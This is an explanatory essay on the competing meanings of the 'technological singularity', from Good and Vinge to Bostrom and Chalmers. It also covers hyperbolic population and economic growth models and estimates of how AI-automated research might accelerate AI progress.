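Good's section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of the article's more than fifty pages. He thought that building such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought, so much of the rest is about how groups of neurons might store memories and meanings. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Good forecast that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way." This is close to the horizon usage, but Good treated the unimaginable society as a result of the explosion, not as its definition.

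Writers often quote the article's best-known sentence without its ending. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Sandberg and Chalmers both end the sentence with a full stop before that condition. So does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), even though MIRI works on how to make such machines safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) prints the whole sentence in *Superintelligence*. The shortened version reads like a promise because it leaves out that everything depends on whether people can control the machine.

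According to Chalmers, Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time." Its reputation grew as writers on the singularity quoted it, and Good eventually got credit for the whole idea. History of Information titles one of its pages *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, though Good had never called the concept by that name.

### Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines

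Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger audience in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In a passage that Transpolitica reprints, he defined the singularity as a future period when fast and far-reaching technological change would permanently transform human life. He expected it to alter the ideas that give people's lives meaning, including their ideas about death. As the book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, indicates, he thought people would change from biological creatures who use technology into mainly technological ones, perhaps with some biological parts.

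Vinge had also discussed joining people to computers, but only as one of several routes to a superhuman mind. Kurzweil saw the merger as the outcome, with humans becoming the superhuman minds instead of being overtaken by them. Vinge doubted that people changed so much would still be the same people.

The two definitions also cover different events. If engineers built a superhuman mind that worked only on pure mathematics and left everyone's life as it was, that would meet Vinge's definition, because a mind greater than ours would exist, but not Kurzweil's. If a rapid series of medical discoveries ended ageing without making anyone more intelligent, that could meet Kurzweil's definition, which doesn't mention intelligence, but not Vinge's.

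They also disagreed about how much anyone could foresee. Vinge had called the future beyond the singularity unknowable, while Kurzweil described life after it in some detail and used exponential trends to predict when it would happen. After 2005, people who said "the singularity" might mean a future that nobody could foresee or an event with a predicted date.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted three schools

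Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste." He divided the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
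| Event horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future different in kind from the past | That future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds are better at increasing intelligence | The process runs away and quickly produces superintelligence |

The core claims support one another, because accelerating technology could produce minds greater than ours, which could then improve themselves and create a very strange world. The strong claims, however, conflict. In Yudkowsky's example, a forecaster makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, her forecast is worthless, because she is trying to outguess minds greater than her own. If the strong explosion claim is true, her curve rises too slowly, because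 people produced the old trend by thinking at the speed of neurons, while machines that took over the research would think at the speed of transistors.

The event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. Supporters of the explosion claim that superhuman minds will keep improving until they meet physical limits, but nobody could know that if the future after such minds appear were absolutely unpredictable. Supporters can still accept a weaker event horizon, at which people foresee that superintelligence will come but not what it will do.

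Yudkowsky listed himself, with Good, as an advocate of the intelligence explosion, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, supported his work. He still said that Vinge's event horizon was the original meaning of "singularity". He thought a school needed premises and conclusions, so he refused to count some definitions as schools. For example, an old FAQ from the Extropians had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition.

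Other writers quickly took up the division. Chalmers called it a useful taxonomy, and LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, includes it in its reference entry, with a note that members mostly use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. For these readers, at least, Yudkowsky's essay made it easier to keep Good's argument without Kurzweil's dates.

### Sandberg's nine definitions

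Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature. He agreed that the three major groupings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, and he credited Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. But he separated some ideas that Yudkowsky had grouped together and added others.

Sandberg's list begins with accelerating change and self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the invention of still better ones. He then separates the intelligence explosion from the emergence of superintelligence, which can happen without any feedback from machines improving themselves. Suppose human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain two points a year. They pass humans after 45 years, although their progress never speeds up. The Singularity Institute used this simpler meaning.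 Sandberg quotes its definition of the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", which doesn't require the new minds to go on to improve themselves.

The last two meanings on the list are the inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, and infinite progress, in which some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg thought few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible. Yet he warned that the word "singularity" led others to assume an infinity was always involved, and so to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible.

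The remaining three definitions have more to do with human understanding and institutions. One is the prediction horizon, which Sandberg attributes to Vinge. In Sandberg's wording, either rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from "our current limited knowledge and experience." This is broader than Vinge's argument because rapid change alone is enough. It also makes the horizon depend on when people make the prediction. Someone in 1900 could not have predicted the social effects of television, but by 1950 people had television sets to study. If a singularity is the point beyond which present knowledge can't predict the future, there is always one ahead, and what matters is how near it is.

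A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation. Posthumans or machines might succeed humanity, for example, or separate systems might join into a larger one that controls them. Sandberg compares this joining to the evolution of multicellular life. At first the larger system does little more than coordinate its parts. Then the parts specialise, the control becomes more effective, and the parts often come to depend on the whole. Sandberg also describes the work of the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who expected people and technology to form a global "superorganism" in a relatively short time, partly through better institutions. This nearly reverses the institutional usage, because Heylighen expected institutions to succeed in coordinating people on a larger scale.

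The new political forms that von Neumann thought the world would need might also count as a phase transition, but it is hard to tell when one has happened. Sandberg admits that the transition is "undefined" without a detailed model of how the parts behave. Someone could argue that the founding of the United Nations or the spread of the internet was a phase transition, and the definition doesn't give us a way to decide.

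In a complexity disaster, closer connections make a society more productive but less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. A shared power grid, for example, lets one region lend electricity to another, but it also lets a fault in one cause a blackout in both. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) describes a model of cities in which growth leads towards a crisis as resources run short. Innovation can postpone the crisis, but the next one comes sooner. Of the nine meanings, the complexity disaster is the closest to the institutional usage, because people have less and less time to find each solution. The cause is different, though, because a society could connect itself too tightly using technology that had hardly changed in decades.

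Bostrom describes a small example of instability in a connected system, though he tells the story for other purposes. On 6 May 2010, a large seller of stock-market futures used an algorithm that sold faster when trading volume was high. High-speed trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold even faster. At the lowest point, the market had lost about a trillion dollars in value. An automatic rule then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. Officials later cancelled the most absurd trades. No human could have reacted in time, but the exchange had written the rule in advance because it expected events of this speed. Trading then went on much as before, so this crisis fell well short of Sandberg's definition.

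Sandberg saw that his nine headings did not cover every possibility. A singularity might transform one small group or the whole economy, and might happen at the speed of computers or over historical time. People also disagreed about whether the important thing was a single event or the long trend behind it. He reported that some critics wanted to avoid the word altogether, but he kept it and classified the models.

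### What the philosophers chose to mean

In 2010, Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it means speed and intelligence going to infinity. In the moderate sense, it means Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers said the moderate sense was "perhaps" the core one and used the word only that way.

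Chalmers explained the strict sense with what he called a speed explosion. Suppose that processors double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are machines running on those processors, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Chalmers accepted that physics would stop the process somewhere, but thought the limit was probably far above human thinking.

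Chalmers made Good's argument more exact by defining three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argued that AI would arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. So a machine equal to an average person would be only the first step towards a singularity in his sense, and the remaining steps could take much of a human lifetime.

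Chalmers qualified each step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be one, and so could a decision to prohibit the research. In his argument, institutions might therefore prevent the singularity, but their falling behind would not cause it.

Choosing this meaning made the subject much easier to examine. A critic could, for example, deny that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, or accept AI+ and doubt the step to AI++. The journal that published Chalmers's article gathered 26 responses, and in his reply he wrote of "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)", as though the terms were interchangeable. But he offered no survey showing that most people used the word this way. The loose sense that he had put aside now included unpredictability, which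 was central to what Yudkowsky had called the word's original meaning.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) defined the technological singularity much more broadly, as an event or phase that would radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. They distinguished a scenario in which software improves itself, as Good described, from one in which people enhance their own minds and bodies until they become a posthuman race.

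The essay introduced a book with the same main title, which gave each scenario its own part. Eden and colleagues also included sceptics, among them the physicist Theodore Modis, whose chapter is called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". Sandberg had listed Modis as a proponent of the inflexion-point definition, so the two sources classified him differently. The wide definition allowed such disagreements, but readers had to check what each contributor was affirming or denying.

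Later philosophers tried to restore some precision to the broad definition. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad follows Eden and colleagues in requiring a singularity hypothesis to specify a quantity, claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Good's quantity would be intelligence, while a different writer might choose computing power.

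### Giving up the word

In January 2013 the organisation best known for studying the singularity dropped the word from its name. Two months later the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, endorsing Eden and colleagues' book, wrote that the singularity had finally become a "scientifically acceptable topic".

The immediate reason the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was the sale of its conference, the Singularity Summit. It sold the event in December 2012 to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two organisations (MIRI, 2013).

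Singularity University had offered courses since 2008 on topics such as how to profit from exponential technology. Transpolitica says the university used "singularity" to mean little more than the rapid disruption when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. Such disruption can ruin a company without changing human life much, and it can happen in one industry after another. This usage made the word more useful to people in business but even less exact for researchers who wanted to discuss a unique break in history.

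MIRI said it chose its particular name partly because researchers had said in its market research that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and partly because it was moving towards more technical research. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* said that "singularity" had become meaningless, but MIRI itself didn't say this. It might have kept the old name for longer without the agreement over the Summit.

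After the name change, MIRI still aimed to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which it had once defined as the singularity, would benefit society. It had begun to prefer Good's term before the change, and wrote about the consequences of an "intelligence explosion" in a paper published as the Singularity Institute. By then it had moved far from Kurzweil's version of the singularity. It said in the paper that AI was probably a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law would not solve it.

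In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people had used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses", and he disliked its "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations." Most of its meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he proposed to use more precise terms instead, chiefly "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

A writer can avoid the confusion by choosing one meaning and keeping to it, as Chalmers did. The connotations are harder to remove, because a reader who associates the singularity with immortality and paradise may still do so after reading the definition. That mattered to Bostrom, who wanted to warn people about an outcome that could be as bad as extinction. He also didn't want his case to depend on curves of economic growth. He wrote that past jumps in growth might suggest another was possible, but that there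 were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously.

Even the more precise terms had problems. Bostrom reported that some experts found the idea of a "human level" of AI ill-defined or misleading. But the terms let people express doubt that machines would become superintelligent without also rejecting Kurzweil's merger or Vinge's unknowable future. Researchers who followed Bostrom lost little by giving up "singularity", and those who kept using the word were probably mainly people who wanted its wider associations.

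Some of Bostrom's reviewers continued to use the term "singularity". The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), wrote that Bostrom had developed the book's back story through "the singularity". A review in the magazine Pacific Standard, headlined *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, compared Bostrom's careful distinctions between fast and slow routes to superintelligence with theological disputes about whether the Rapture would come before or after the Great Tribulation.

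## Does accelerating progress ever reach a mathematical singularity?

Hardly anyone who studies the technological singularity believes progress will become infinite. But some growth formulas do become infinite on a definite date, and several researchers have fitted them to human history. The exponential curves Kurzweil made famous never become infinite. Whether a curve does depends on how its doubling time changes.

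### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. Savings at 1% interest double about every 70 years, whether the account holds ten pounds or ten million. The amounts eventually become enormous, but they are finite on every date. Something that doubled every 16 years for 1,600 years would grow by a factor with 31 digits, and would still take another 16 years to double again. The date at which a graph of exponential growth seems to bend sharply upwards depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

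In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before a fixed date. The formula is x = k/(T − t), where t is the present date, T is the fixed date and k is a constant. The table below sets k at 16 and compares the result with an exponential that doubles every eight years.

| Years left before T | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
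| 2 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 0 | no value | 4 |

The hyperbola's first doubling takes eight years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 16 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before T. At T the formula divides by zero, so the curve has a pole there. After T it gives negative numbers, which make no sense for a population or an economy.

Doubling times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. If the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, a thousand doublings take about seven and a half years and a million take about fourteen. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but the total time for all the doublings has no limit, so the quantity is finite at every date.

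Sandberg gives a simple test for models in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of existing knowledge. If the power is one, growth is exponential. If it is even slightly above one, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite time, called a pole, though that time may be far away. For example, with a power of 1.1, an economy that now grew by 3% a year would grow by about 3.2% a year after doubling once and 3.4% after doubling twice, and would become infinite in about 330 years.

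### The doomsday formula of 1960

The best-known hyperbola in this subject describes the number of people on earth. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) suggested that a larger human population might grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate and so might be better at overcoming natural hazards. If the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, the population follows a hyperbola. The paper disagreed with the usual view that a population grows more slowly as it fills its environment, which is true of fruit flies in a milk bottle because they compete for food.

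They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and found that the following formula fitted best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is close to one, so the curve is nearly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is small for figures covering two thousand years.

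The number 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, which falls on von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The prediction was also conditional. According to the article's subtitle, population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that if that happened, their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." They wanted people to prevent this by having smaller families, averaging just over two children.

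The table compares the formula with rounded figures for the actual population. The last column gives the annual growth rate needed to stay on the curve.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% |
| 2023 | 46.9 billion | 8.1 billion | 25.6% |

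The formula failed decades before the date it gives, though exactly when depends on whether one looks at the growth rate or the number of people. According to the foundation Open Philanthropy, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required only 1.7% in 1968, so the population was still pulling ahead of the curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, says the population and the curve began to diverge in the early 1970s, as actual growth slowed while the required rate kept rising. But the population had built up a lead, and the mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday.

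Growth stopped following the hyperbolic curve because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, which Sandberg describes, more people produce more new technology, and the technology feeds more people, who all remain at subsistence level. Population and technology therefore both grow hyperbolically. Once parents spent the gains on a better life instead of a larger family, better technology no longer led to more inventors in the same way.

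Human biology would have prevented the population from following the formula to the singularity anyway. The formula's doubling time is about half the time remaining until the singularity, so from the spring of 2025 the population would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy lasts.

### A later fit, with a pole in 2030

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the pole. The figures from about 1800 to 2000 fall close to a line that reaches zero in 2030.

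For the years before 1700, however, Yakovenko found a much slower curve, whose pole is in the year 3130. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. This conflicts with the 1960 article's claim that Elizabeth I could have used the population figures of her day to predict doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, even someone with good data in 1700 would have been wrong by eleven centuries, because the pole's position depended on an industrial revolution that had not yet happened.

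After 2000 the plotted figures turn away from zero. Yakovenko therefore replaced the pole with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average loss of about 75 million people a year. The fall comes from a mathematical technique, familiar in quantum physics, that keeps a line from crossing zero. This technique makes the decline roughly a mirror image of the rise, but nothing known about births and deaths requires that. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had removed the pole with a formula in which the population levels off instead. Yakovenko shows that Kapitza's formula fits recent data less well, but a good fit to the rise is weak evidence about the fall.

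### The missing singularity in Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil's critics often point out that he predicts a singularity from exponential growth, which doesn't have one. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes a version of this argument in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He writes that the speed and capacity of computers had doubled roughly every 18 months for fifty years, or 33 doublings and a ten-billion-fold increase. That is remarkably fast, but it is still ordinary exponential growth. For the rate of improvement in machine intelligence to become infinite, its doubling time would have to fall to zero, and Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect that.

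Felten also claims that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a comment on the post, pointing out that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. Christiano is right about the past, but population also shows that faster-than-exponential growth can stop well before the point where it would become infinite.

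Some theories also predict infinite growth at a finite time. Sandberg describes one by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which machines with nearly human ability join the researchers who improve computers. The more researchers there are, human or artificial, the faster computing power doubles. Depending on how much money goes into AI, computing power in the model becomes infinite anywhere from less than five to more than twenty years after such machines first appear. This result depends on assuming that the feedback never weakens, and Felten could reasonably object that nobody has given a reason to believe that.

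Korotayev makes the opposite criticism. He thinks Kurzweil's data do contain a singularity, but that Kurzweil missed it because he called the curve exponential. The data are 27 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis collected, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. Korotayev calculated how often milestones occurred over time and found that the rate closely followed 2.054/(2029 − t), a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029. This formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around 29 CE and one per century around 1829. A separate list of milestones by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same curve, which goes to infinity in 2027.

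The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because people remember and record more of the recent past. If a historian lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, the gaps between them halve each time, so the list produces a hyperbola with a pole at the date of writing, even if important events happened at a steady rate. Modis and Panov used entirely different sources, which is good evidence that neither copied the other, but they compiled their lists within a few years of each other, so this bias would push both poles towards the same period. Korotayev had serious doubts about how they had chosen and dated their milestones until he saw how well the curves agreed. Population estimates do not have this bias, although the early ones are rough.

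Kurzweil avoided the pole at least partly on purpose. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, he said it was hard to justify knowledge growing at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than one. He preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, partly because he thought infinite information unlikely. This type of growth has no pole, and its doubling times eventually shrink much like the sequence of a half, a third and a quarter of a year. Kurzweil's position is therefore consistent, but he has to date his singularity by something other than the shape of the curve.

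### Hanson's growth modes

Economic growth could also have sped up in a few jumps, with steady exponential growth between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted three such modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world production over two million years. Sandberg gives their doubling times as 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, and reports that a hyperbola fitted the same data less well.

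In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson used "singularity" for an overwhelming departure from past trends, and suggested that machines with human-level intelligence might cause the next one. By that definition, agriculture and industry would also have been singularities. An excerpt on Econlib (2008) gives his estimate that growth could quickly become 60 to 250 times faster, cutting the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months instead. Growth at any of these rates would be extraordinary but still finite.

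Hanson's forecast is based on just two past transitions, and he said in 2000 that the pattern only "weakly" suggested another. His starting point, the doubling time of the industrial economy, was 6.3 years in the earlier paper and about 15 in the later article.

David Roodman, who studied world production since 10,000 BCE for Open Philanthropy, found some support both for a smooth curve and for jumps. A curve that reaches infinity around 2047 fitted the whole series well. But when he fitted his model only to the years up to 1700 and simulated what would come next, actual production in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Production in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high given the earlier figures, which suggests that industrialisation was a real break, as Hanson thought. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

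It may be impossible to choose between the two pictures using such data. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* said that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal argument. Nobody measured world production in 5000 BCE, so estimates of it come mostly from guesses about how many people were alive.

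### What a pole can tell us

Roodman also calculated that, starting from 2019, his fitted model had a one in 10^69 chance of its output never becoming infinite. Nobody should be that confident about a real economy, because the figure only measures how rarely growth stops in a model with no shortage of energy or raw materials. Roodman recognised that the model had projected "an impossible future."

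Sandberg compares poles in growth models with those in theories of gravity. In Newton's formula, the attraction between two points becomes infinite as the distance between them falls to zero. Physicists conclude from this that the formula stops applying at very short distances, but they still use it for planets. Similarly, the 1960 formula described population well until about 1970, and its pole showed only that it couldn't stay accurate forever.

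Some researchers think we can learn more than this from a pole. Sandberg quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who believe that such poles "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime." Korotayev similarly argues that von Foerster's formula showed that the old pattern of population growth was about to end. But the change came about half a century before the pole, so the formula gave at most a latest possible date for it. The formula also didn't show whether population would crash, level off or decline slowly.

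Korotayev thinks technological progress has also begun to slow. But he wrote in 2018, before much of the recent progress in AI, and slower population growth doesn't necessarily mean slower technological progress. If engineers can copy software that does research, the number of researchers could rise faster than the human population. Even then, a hyperbola fitted to measures of AI would have the same limitation as one fitted to population.

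Treating the singularity as a point in time requires choosing a threshold for growth to cross. In a comment on Felten's post, Christiano said he expected growth rates to stop rising eventually, but asked whether the economy might first grow by 10% or even 100% a year. He thought most people would call a large enough increase a singularity. Yakovenko compares the pace of change with a human lifetime. In the distant past, population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so people hardly noticed systematic change during their lives. By his calculation, society now changes within a single lifetime.

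For the horizon usage, the threshold would be how far ahead people need to see. Suppose a city planner can foresee the effects of one doubling of a technology but not of two. If the technology's growth is hyperbolic, she can see eight years ahead when 16 years remain before the pole, but only one year ahead when two years remain. A railway planner would lose the foresight they need long before someone planning next month's bus timetable.

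In the institutional sense, the singularity would come when technology doubles faster than an institution can respond. On the same hyperbola, a regulator that takes five years to write new rules falls behind ten years before the curve reaches infinity, because from then on the technology doubles in less than five years. If the regulator learns to write rules in two and a half years, it keeps up until five years before that point.

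Exponential growth has no such moment. If the technology doubles every eight years, the five-year regulator always finishes in time, and if it doubles every four years, the regulator never does. But an institution can still run out of capacity. A court that can hear 1,000 cases a year and now receives 125 will be full in six years if its caseload doubles every two years. Doubling the number of judges would give it two more years.

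## How does the singularity differ from the arrival of AGI?

AGI is a level of ability, while most uses of "singularity" concern change in the wider world. Suppose a company builds a machine that can do any office job as well as a person, and locks it in a cellar the day it is finished. AGI has arrived, but nothing outside the cellar has changed. An examiner could confirm the arrival by testing the machine for a week. To find out whether a singularity had begun, she would usually have to look outside the cellar. In the acceleration usage, she would compare the pace of technological change with its pace in earlier decades. In the horizon usage, she would ask how much of the future people could still foresee, and in the institutional usage, whether courts, schools and regulators were keeping up.

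The machine in the cellar would be enough to show that a singularity had happened only in the AGI usage, where "singularity" and "AGI" mean nearly the same thing. In the other three usages, AGI might cause a singularity, but that is a prediction that could be wrong.

### Standards for AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system that outperformed people at jobs earning 60% of all wages would arguably qualify, even if it couldn't do plumbing or childcare. The charter also doesn't specify whether the system has to beat the average worker or the best one.

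Marcus applies a much stricter standard in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, requiring AGI to be "as good or better than the best human." He uses ten test tasks from a bet he made 18 months earlier with AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, existing AI could do no more than two of them soon after Altman's podcast in July 2026. But a machine could fail most such tests and still satisfy the charter, because work at the level of the best human makes up only a small part of the economy. Two people could therefore agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree by years about when AGI arrived.

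The disagreement is hard to avoid because AI's abilities are so uneven. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, on two leading models of spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Mollick didn't know whether they were AGI, because the term is hard to define, but he thought one could credibly call them "Jagged AGI". By this he meant that they were superhuman at enough things to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took a human expert to tell where they could be trusted. The charter allows strengths in some jobs to make up for weaknesses in others, but a jagged system fails Marcus's standard until it has no gaps left.

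Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that an AGI would also have to understand the physical world. The machine in the cellar might fail that test if it knew only about office work. But none of these standards requires the world to change at a particular speed once a system meets it.

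### AGI whose effects spread slowly

Suppose the machine in the cellar is so expensive to run that the company can afford only 100,000 copies, in a country with 30 million office workers. The copies add about 0.3% to the office workforce, which few people outside the company would notice. But if the company doubles the number every year, it will have 25.6 million copies after eight years, nearly as many as there are human office workers. AGI would have arrived eight years before it had much effect on the labour market, and governments could use those years to prepare.

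Even cheap copies would take time to have an effect, since firms would have to reorganise their work around them. The same delay makes it hard to tell from economic figures what AI can already do. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were reporting that AI had made them two or three times more productive. Robin Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't then have doubled or tripled too. The AI blogger Zvi replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that contracts and salary rules hold pay down, so scientists might get a rise of about 10%, and that wages lag behind technical change by years. He credited the economics to OpenAI's o3-pro model. His answer explains how the scientists could be right but doesn't show that they are, because their pay would also stay the same if they had overestimated their productivity.

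According to Blockchain.News' *AGI Without Singularity* (2026), Mollick argued on X on 24 February 2026 that people overlook a realistic future in which AGI arrives without a singularity, because public discussion presents AI as either catastrophe or salvation. He thinks they therefore put off decisions they need to make now.

This argument requires AGI without a singularity to be plausible, but not the most likely outcome. A town that expects either a flood that will wash everything away or no rain at all has no reason to repair its drains, but the repairs are worth making if ordinary heavy rain is a real possibility. Similarly, rules about who answers for an AI's mistakes would be useful if AGI spread over twenty years, but people who expected either paradise or extinction might never write them.

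The main objection to treating AGI and the singularity as separate events is that AI research is intellectual work. A machine that could do most intellectual work could probably help design its successor, so its abilities might rise quickly in the laboratory even if its effects spread slowly through offices. Whether a singularity would soon follow AGI therefore depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

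### Faster research without AGI

An AI could speed up AI research without being good at everything. It might write software, run experiments and interpret the results better than any human researcher, yet be useless in a law court or a hospital. Such an AI would fall short of Marcus's standard for AGI, and perhaps of the charter's too. But if AI progress became fast enough, the result could still count as a singularity in the acceleration sense.

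*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the first, AI improves the software used to build AI, such as training methods. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, and eventually do everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect the data they need from their own staff. Data on chip design is harder for them to collect, because chip designers work for other firms and often pass their skills from master to apprentice.

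The software loop is also the quickest. Training a new leading model takes about three months. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but making enough chips to matter takes many months. Building a new chip factory takes years.

Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much more efficient AI software becomes each time the total research done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient can do twice as much. If each doubling of total research also doubles the software's efficiency, growth is exponential. If the gain is larger, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and if it is smaller, each takes longer, even though AI is still doing all the research.

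Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies a simple version of this model and assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doublings of output per doubling of research | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 96 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 4.4 months |

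At the low end of the range, full automation speeds up progress only briefly. At the high end, the next few doublings would take less time than training a model takes now, so training time would limit progress unless AI shortened it. We can't tell from the available evidence which row is closest to the truth. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software improvements alone could keep accelerating at about 50%. It rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip designs, and to about 90% if AI and robots can make the chips too. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower.

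Acceleration would eventually meet physical limits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, before then, software could improve enough to multiply effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it, by ten trillion (13 orders of magnitude). They also calculate that, if the recent pattern holds, this would amount to only about four improvements the size of the step from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3. A singularity would therefore look much smaller measured by new abilities than by effective computing power.

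They don't say how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion, because they consider any threshold fairly arbitrary. They would also count a case where replacing human researchers made progress much faster but the pace then stayed the same.

Automated research and AGI would probably arrive close together. Researchers read widely, plan months of work and judge which results matter, so an AI that could replace them might already be quite general. Even if it weren't, it might build a general successor within a few training runs. A year of very fast research before AGI therefore seems more plausible than a decade.

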